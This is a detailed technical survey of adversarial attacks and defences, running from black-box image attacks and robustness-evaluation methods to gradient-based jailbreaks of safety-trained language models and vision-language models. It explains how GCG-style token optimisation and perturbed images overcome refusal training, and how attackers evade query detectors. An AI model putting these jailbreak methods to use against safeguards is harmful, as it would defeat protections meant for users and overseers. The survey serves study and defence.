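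On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images, with a median of 296 queries. Sign-OPT, which was designed for L2, succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. HopSkipJump's result is hard to reconcile with its original test on the same type of network, where the median L-infinity change was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the attacks were within 0.05.

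RayS also showed that some defences were less robust than they had seemed. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with adversarial interpolation, had 75.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 46.9% under RayS. PGD was the stronger attack on a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, reducing accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 54.0% under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss such as cross-entropy can be a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary directly.

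### Triangles and circles

Other attacks rely on simple geometry. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat near the image, estimates its orientation, and moves to the closest point on it. SurFree searches along a circle until it meets the boundary, without estimating a gradient.

The Triangle Attack, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, doesn't try to stay on the boundary. The original image, the current adversarial image and the next candidate form a triangle. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines,

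new distance / old distance = sin(180° − α − β) / sin α.

The distance shrinks whenever β + 2α is greater than 180°. For example, with α at 90° and β at 20°, the ratio is 0.94, so the candidate is 6% closer. The attack picks a random plane through the two known images and tries a small β in both directions. If neither candidate fools the model, it tries another plane. If one does, it searches for the largest β that works. It raises α after a success and lowers it after a failure.

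The planes come from smooth wave patterns like those in SimBA-DCT, since the method did very poorly when applied directly to pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeds more often within 1,000 queries on ImageNet than six earlier attacks, including HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree. *ADBA* (2024) again compares directions, but uses an approximate distance to the boundary to tell which of two is better. It reports beating four leading attacks on six ImageNet networks.

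### Distortion at equal budgets

Label-only attacks almost always produce some adversarial image, so a fair comparison fixes the number of queries and measures how much the image changes. The table gives the median L2 change in tests by Chen and colleagues, all on ResNets.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
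| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump did best at every query budget. On ImageNet, an L2 change of 9.75 averages about six steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.84 averages about half a step. Targeted attacks were much harder. HopSkipJump's targeted change after 20,000 queries was still larger than its untargeted change after 1,000.

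Cheng and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, while Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change to the image. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's average change after 30,000 queries was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for Opt and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack.

However, figures from different papers don't agree well. In the Sign-OPT test, the Boundary Attack got below an L2 change of 3.0 on only 16.6% of images after 30,000 queries. In the HopSkipJump test, the same attack had a median L2 change of 2.71 after 20,000 queries. Both tests used a ResNet-50, so differences in code, settings or images must have had a large effect.

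### A guarantee with strict conditions

The Contract and Conquer method of Chistyakova and Pautov comes with a proof of success under certain conditions. It trains a surrogate for each image:

1. Query the target on about 300 images similar to the one under attack, and train the surrogate on the labels.
2. Attack the surrogate with MI-FGSM and try the result on the target.
3. If the target gives the correct label, add the failed image and its label to the training set.
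4. Shrink the search region around the failed image, retrain the surrogate and repeat.

The radius of the new region is at most 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts, so successive attempts get closer together. Eventually two consecutive attempts are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. The surrogate has also learned to label the previous attempt as the target does. So if the surrogate misclassifies the new attempt, the target must have misclassified the previous one, and the attack would already have succeeded.

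The proof has three conditions. The surrogate must match the target's label on every training image, with at least a margin m, defined as half the gap between its two highest probabilities. Its gradients must stay below a bound G. And the attack on the surrogate must succeed in every round. If R is the radius of the first search region, the method then succeeds before round n, where n is the first round for which

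0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × R ≤ m/G.

With R at 0.125, as in the experiments, and illustrative values of 0.1 for m and 10 for G, this takes about 250 rounds.

The third assumption is demanding, although Chistyakova and Pautov call their assumptions mild. If the target has no adversarial example in the search region, the surrogate learns the correct label for every failed attempt. Once the region is small enough, the surrogate's output cannot change enough to give a wrong label. The attack on the surrogate then fails, so the guarantee does not apply to a target that is robust within the budget.

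The experiments on ImageNet allowed only 500 queries per image. After the first 300, the attack tries ten images per round, which leaves about 20 rounds. Over those rounds, the guaranteed limit on the radius shrinks by less than a fifth. Ordinary transfer probably accounts for most of the successes.

Using only predicted labels, the method fooled a ResNet-50 on all 100 images, with an average L-infinity change of 0.153. GeoDA averaged 0.180 and HopSkipJump 0.361. These changes are large, since even the smallest is almost five times 8/255. The method's average also exceeds its stated search radius of 0.125, which should be impossible, so either the setting or the result is wrong.

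### Remembering earlier queries

At Google's 2019 price, these attacks would cost from about $30 for 20,000 queries to $1,800 for 1.2 million. According to Chen and colleagues, Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so the smallest attack would take about 11 minutes and the largest about 11 hours.

A service can make label-only attacks harder by looking for thousands of near-copies of one image, since ordinary customers send many different images. A detector from 2019 condenses each query into a short list of numbers and compares it with earlier queries from the same account. An attacker with several accounts can avoid this, so Blacklight, from 2022, keeps one database for all users. It stores fingerprints of small sections of each image and flags a new image that shares too many of them. PIHA, from 2023, uses fingerprints designed to stay similar when an image changes slightly. Attacks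 designed to evade such detectors have since weakened several of them.

Harmless sources can also send near-copies, as a security camera does when its view barely changes. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a second check to distinguish such queries from attacks. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries, then looks at how the model's score for the first image's class changes across each group. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas Lee and colleagues expected a camera's scores to vary without a trend. The defender can run this check even if customers see only labels.

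In a test on ImageNet with 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 queries long, the new detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged 96 of the 100 camera sequences. When tuned to avoid false alarms, it caught only 41 attacks. In a separate test with mixed traffic, the new detector identified attacks on ImageNet within 45 queries on average.

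The evidence that the defence works against adaptive attackers is weaker. Two adaptive attacks did not succeed within 50,000 queries, but the test used only 20 images per dataset and covered only the similarity check. The check for drift could also raise false alarms when a scene changes steadily, as a street does at dusk.

### When some queries cost more

The comparisons above count every query equally. This makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee per query, but not if the target is a filter that blocks banned images. An accepted upload has almost no consequence for the attacker, while a blocked one may bring a warning or a ban. Blocked queries are those on the original side of the boundary, and efficient attacks make many of them. About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps and of HopSkipJump's random points fall there. As RayS runs out of useful flips, nearly all of its checks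 fall there too.

Binary search has the same problem. Locating the boundary to within 1/1024 of a line's length takes ten queries, of which the filter might block five. The attacker could instead start on the accepted side and move towards the original in steps of 1/1024. If the boundary is halfway along, this takes 512 queries, but the filter blocks only the last. The slower method is better for the attacker if a blocked query is more than about 127 times as bad as an accepted one.

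Ranking attacks by total queries may therefore be wrong for such a filter. A transfer attack could do better than its success rate suggests, because it sends one image per attempt and the filter blocks only the failures. The slow search along the line sends hundreds of near-copies. The filter accepts almost all of them, but a detector that stores past queries could flag them.

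## From 2018: how broken defences changed the way robustness is tested

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it with an unsuitable attack. This was true of defensive distillation, which researchers broke in 2016, and three studies between 2017 and 2020 broke or weakened 30 more defences. The researchers mostly used familiar tools but adapted them to each defence. The tests now expected of a new defence grew out of these failures.

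### Ten detectors

Researchers had struggled to build networks that classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject the examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors.

Many of the designers had tested their defences only against weak attacks. For example, one detector, which took its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA. Carlini and Wagner tried their own 2016 attack, without trying to evade the detector. The detector caught 81% of those examples and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

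An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool two models at once. Carlini and Wagner joined them into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is

(D(x) + 1) × the largest ordinary logit,

where D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the largest ordinary logit is 2 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra logit is 3 and the answer is "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the extra logit is 1 and the ordinary label stands. They then ran their usual attack on the combined classifier. One MNIST detector had been 98% accurate against an attacker who ignored it, but this attack evaded it every time. The average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

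Another detector worked only because of a quirk in MNIST. Pixels at the border of a digit are almost always exactly 0, and attacks made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, the same method found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

The strongest of the ten detectors ran the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of examples made on a combined classifier. Carlini and Wagner then attacked several fixed copies of the network together, each with different units switched off, and evaded the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. Five of the ten added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them.

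*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of weak defences and found them not much harder to evade than the individual defences.

### Obfuscated gradients

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers in 2018 with defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that did not guide an attacker, which they called obfuscated gradients. Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence, whereas one-step adversarial training produces masking as the network learns.

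Athalye and colleagues found three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences have "shattered" gradients because they include a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding, or that causes numerical errors. Others make random choices, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. The rest process each image in a long loop, where the gradient can vanish or explode. For instance, if each of 50 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

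The table gives each defence's accuracy under attacks that Athalye and colleagues designed for it. Most tests used an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The budget for cascade training was half as large, and the tests of input transformations and Defense-GAN limited the L2 norm instead.

| Defence | Method | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
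| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
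| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made on another network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Only the last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. The accuracy under attack claimed for cascade training was just 16%.

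### Approximating the backward pass

A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces any step that has no useful gradient with a similar smooth function.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and changing it slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the exact gradient is zero. On the backward pass, BPDA treats the rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged. If the loss has a slope of 3 at the rounded value, the attacker uses that slope for the original pixel and brightens it. Two steps of 0.02 bring the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss rises by about 0.3.

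These gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth function on the forward pass too. This was much less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, because the attacker is then optimising against a different model from the one that classifies the image.

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on examples from their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

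### Averaging over randomness

Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against defences that make random choices. They compute the gradient several times, with new random choices each time, and follow the average.

Suppose a defence picks one of three ways to resize an image at random, with equal probability, and the gradient of the loss for one pixel is 5 with the first and −1 with each of the others. An attacker who uses a single gradient has a two-in-three chance of darkening the pixel. The average of the three gradients is 1, so brightening the pixel raises the expected loss.

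Random resizing had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tried. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a successful attack only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

Long loops need another approach, reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce, so the attacker can search among the generator's own outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples there that would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The real version finds the closest output only approximately, which happened to disrupt the attack, so they had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

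### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack has failed because of its gradients:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack searches the same region with more information, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone with the weights can run any black-box attack too, so having the weights can't be a disadvantage.
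- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. The attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else, so an error certainly exists.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses. Very few random changes fool a network, so a search with a useful gradient should do better than 100,000 or more random tries.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger region contains every change that the smaller one allowed and many others.

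The thermometer paper's own results showed the second sign. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

A test can show none of these signs and still be wrong, as a study of 13 later defences found.

### Thirteen more defences

Designers of defences had begun to test them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. Almost none did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The designers of 12 confirmed the results.

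Most of these designers had tried to attack their own defences, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited theirs. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, and looked for the simplest attack that would exploit the weakness, which required no new techniques.

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With one winner, the outputs (3, 2.9, 1) become (3, 0, 0), but if a slight change to the image gives (2.9, 3, 1), they become (0, 3, 0). The loss therefore jumps constantly as the image changes, and the gradient at any point is valid only very close to it. For each step of their attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. This reduced the defence's reported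 accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, when combined with adversarial training, from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adding the defence had therefore undone the benefit of adversarial training.

Another defence detects adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the logits shift in an unusual way. Carlini and Wagner's attack usually stops so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the label, while PGD goes so far past it that the network is unusually confident, so both kinds of example stand out. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image under attack until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise. The original tests of this defence had shown no clear warning sign.

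A third defence gives each class its own detector and chooses the class with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Adding 2 to all three raises the attack's objective from 3 to 5 but leaves the label unchanged. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the flaw is in the objective. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised the gap between its score and the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, so this defence kept some of its robustness.

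They concluded that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They advised researchers to treat earlier attacks only as a basic check and to concentrate on new ones designed for the defence being tested.

### AutoAttack

Designing such an attack takes an expert's time, and researchers may not try very hard to break their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for every defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune.

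Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and adds some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

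1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check.
2. The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size was not halved then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, the loss has to rise in at least 15 of the 19 steps. After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. Early steps therefore explore the region and later ones refine the result.

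One Auto-PGD attack uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where Z_y is the logit of the true class. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, DLR is −1/2. If a network multiplies its logits by 100, as defensive distillation did, DLR is −100/200, which is the same. Cross-entropy's gradient would round to zero. Carlini and Wagner's logit gap does not vanish, but it changes with the scale of the logits. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit gap and 48.53% with DLR.

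The last two parts are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. AutoAttack runs targeted versions of DLR and FAB against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 80, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone and 20% under both combined.

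The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 8/255. All figures are accuracies under attack.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training from a random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
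| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The last two rows show why one attack is not enough. FAB failed on every image that the k-winners-take-all network had classified correctly, while Square Attack did well. On the network in the last row, the cross-entropy attack almost always failed, while the DLR attack always succeeded.

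Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Several defences that had been reported as stronger than PGD training were considerably weaker.

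### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed suite

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, so that researchers could compare defences under the same test. Bunzel calls it the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. By 2022 it ranked more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, since another attack may succeed more often. The 2022 paper also tried to improve on AutoAttack by automatically searching for good combinations of its component attacks.

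AutoAttack's standard settings do not suit defences that make random choices. Square Attack may keep a change that helped only by chance, and FAB stops so close to the boundary that a small variation in the network can undo the attack. For these defences, Croce and Hein generally averaged 20 gradients per step in Auto-PGD and 20 scores per change in Square Attack, and left out FAB. With averaging, one network's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. In six of their nine tests, the random component had little effect, so they attacked without averaging. All nine tests gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

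Defences that adapt to each input pose a different problem for a fixed attack. Some rebuild the image before classifying it, as PixelDefend does, and one of the 13 defences in the 2020 study, a detector, runs a small attack on every image. A fixed attack must either pass gradients through this process, where they may vanish, or ignore the process and attack a model other than the defended one. The best way around this problem depends on the defence. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, because it tries only to change the label.

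Even on an ordinary classifier, a fixed suite of attacks can miss many adversarial examples. AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, while an attack tailored to the defence left a similar network with almost none. Designers can also tune their defences against a public suite, and a defence can stop all four attacks while adversarial examples remain.

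A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no permitted change can alter a network's answer on a given image. Attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower one. For one MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the network's designers had proved at least 93.32%. The true figure lies between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. But in 2020, provable methods could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training against large perturbations on CIFAR-10.

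### Defences and tests in 2026

Defences with many parts are hard to test. One of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined three neural networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. Its results varied so much that it misclassified 5 to 10% of unaltered images by chance when someone submitted them repeatedly. Attacking the detector that runs its own small attack could take several minutes per image, because the attacker had to rerun that small attack at every attempt.

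Recent papers use stronger standard attacks than those of 2017, but some still leave out attacks designed for the defence. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. The detector combines three small scoring models with a linear SVM, all of which use CLIP's internal features. At a budget of 3/255, it detected 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary images. It also detected at least 99.48% of examples from four other attacks, including AutoAttack.

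All five attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded detectors that had scored almost as well against attacks that ignored them. VoteAlign's scoring models and SVM have gradients, so an attacker could include them in the attack's objective or try to match the internal features of an ordinary image. Until someone tries this, the 99.97% applies only to attackers who do not know about the detector.

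The reward-trained classifiers that Zou and colleagues presented in June 2026 show one of the classic warning signs. Their strongest version, which combined rewards with adversarial training, had 46.91% accuracy on PGD examples made on that network, but only 22.56% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without rewards. The direct attack was therefore missing many errors.

Combining rewards with adversarial training may still help. Against all the attacks in Zou and colleagues' version of AutoAttack, the combination kept 32.41% accuracy, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training without rewards. But these tests do not rule out gradient masking. On a network trained with rewards alone, successive PGD steps often pointed in partly opposite directions, which suggests a rough loss surface. An obvious next test would be to average gradients over nearby points, as Tramèr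 and colleagues did for k-winners-take-all. Zou and colleagues list the lack of tailored attacks as a limitation.

### Attacks written by AI

Language models might be able to supply these missing tests, because a model that can read and write code could, unlike a fixed suite, design a different attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such systems could break defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises, but only 13% of real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

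The systems broke some of the real defences but failed against most, which partly supports the 2020 view that automation cannot replace an expert. The figures date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the rates probably understate what an agent could do by the end of 2026.

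## From 2017: gradient attacks on text and on models that read images

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, so PGD can't be applied directly to text. Attacks on text instead use the gradient to choose which words to swap. This approach fooled small text classifiers in 2017, and by 2023 it could make safety-trained language models give answers they normally refuse to give. Models that accept images as well as text again give attackers a continuous input to alter. In 2026, images altered using free public models still misled commercial ones.

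### Between two words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. PGD can run on these numbers because the loss has a gradient with respect to them, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any token. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1.0, 0.2) and the embedding of "fine" is (0.6, 0.9). PGD might move "good" to (0.9, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any word and is still closest to "good".

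Norms also fail to measure changes in meaning, including the L0 norm when it counts changed words. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word but reverses a film review, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) point out in *HotFlip*. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Changing single characters is more likely to preserve the meaning, because readers can usually still recognise a misspelt word.

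### Estimating every swap at once

HotFlip represents each position in the text as a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current token. Swapping token a for token b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so

change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible token at every position.

In this example, the vocabulary has three words, "good", "fine" and "decent", and a classifier gives "a good film" an 82% probability of being positive, which corresponds to a loss of 0.2. The table lists invented values for the position that "good" occupies.

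| Word | Gradient entry | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.4 | – | – |
| fine | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The estimate ranks "fine" above "decent", but swapping in "fine" raises the loss only to 0.6, which leaves the probability of a positive review at 55%. Swapping in "decent" raises the loss to 1.3 and lowers the probability to 27%, so the label changes. The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a word is a large change. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate. HotFlip itself relies on the estimates, but after each swap it recomputes the gradient and keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps.

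Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Changing up to 10% of the characters made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words was much harder. To preserve the meaning, they required each new word to have an embedding similar to the old word's and the same part of speech. With one or two such swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. The low rate may be due more to these strict rules than to the classifier's robustness.

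Adversarial training with HotFlip cut the attack's success rate on the news classifier from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training with small perturbations of the embeddings cut it only to 87.43%. Those perturbations produce embeddings that don't correspond to any real token.

### Triggers for any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when placed in front of almost any text. Such a trigger is the textual counterpart of a universal perturbation. Their search averages the gradient of the loss L over a batch of texts and estimates the effect of replacing a token's embedding e with another, e′, as (e′ − e) · ∇L. It then tests the best candidates on the batch. They also tried PGD, but the linear estimate converged faster.

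Adding one word reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Adding three words reduced it to 29.1%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%.

The triggers also transferred between models. In one test, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for single-word triggers using two models and tried them on a third. For pairs where the second sentence did follow, the third model's accuracy fell from 90.88% to an average of 0.6% over the five best triggers. For contradictory pairs, it fell by only about 19 points. The trigger words matched known biases in the dataset, so models trained on it had probably learned the same shortcuts.

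### Language models trained to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training withstands text optimised to defeat it. They used two existing attacks that could each change 30 tokens. The stronger one made GPT-2, which had no safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase up to 84% of the time, but it succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had safety training.

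To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They tried up to a million short texts on GPT-2 until one produced a very unlikely next word, then tested whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect. The stronger attack solved 11.1% of these cases, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness, and they conjectured that a better search would succeed.

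A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented a stronger gradient-guided search, known as GCG. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG makes 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens, with 512 queries at each of 500 steps. A 20-step PGD attack on an image needs 20 gradients. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that text optimised this way on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, but cites other work that questions how well it transfers.

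Later commercial models have been harder to attack. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved gradient search succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but rarely on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The best method in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded 46.67% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5, where most rival methods never succeeded. Often the model had begun to comply before a separate filter blocked the answer, so these rates measure the whole service rather than the model alone.

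### Pictures as a continuous input

Many models that read images first pass the picture through a vision encoder, often a version of CLIP. Another layer converts the encoder's output into vectors like those for text tokens, and the language model processes both together. The image vectors don't have to match those of any word. An attacker can therefore compute a gradient back to the pixels and run PGD without rounding the result to a token.

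Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems this way, with up to 500 steps and no effective limit on how much the image could change. The attack produced the chosen toxic phrase every time. The average L2 change was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.5 to 2.7 for two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these figures suggest a factor of three to five. The attack started from random noise, so the results don't show how visible the changes would be in a photograph.

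Images optimised to overcome one model's refusals rarely work on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested such attacks on more than 40 open models that read images. An image always worked on the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on the rest, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model. Optimising an image against eight models at once didn't make it work on others.

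Transfer improved only between very similar models. When two models shared starting weights and had overlapping training data, an image made to attack one raised the other's score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. An image made to attack eight such models together usually came close to full success on a ninth. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better transfer with a smoother loss, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting the surrogate.

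### From open encoders to commercial models

Making a model misread a picture is easier than making it break its rules, because the attacker needs to mislead only the vision encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered one photograph so that commercial models would describe another. Their method, M-Attack, repeats three steps 300 times:

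1. Crop the altered image at random, keeping at least half of it, and enlarge the crop to full size.
2. Measure how closely its embedding matches that of the target picture, averaged over three public CLIP encoders.
3. Take a gradient-sign step that increases the match, and clip the result to the budget.

Random cropping has a similar purpose to random resizing in earlier transfer attacks. Without cropping, the match on the surrogate models was closer, but most attacks on commercial models failed.

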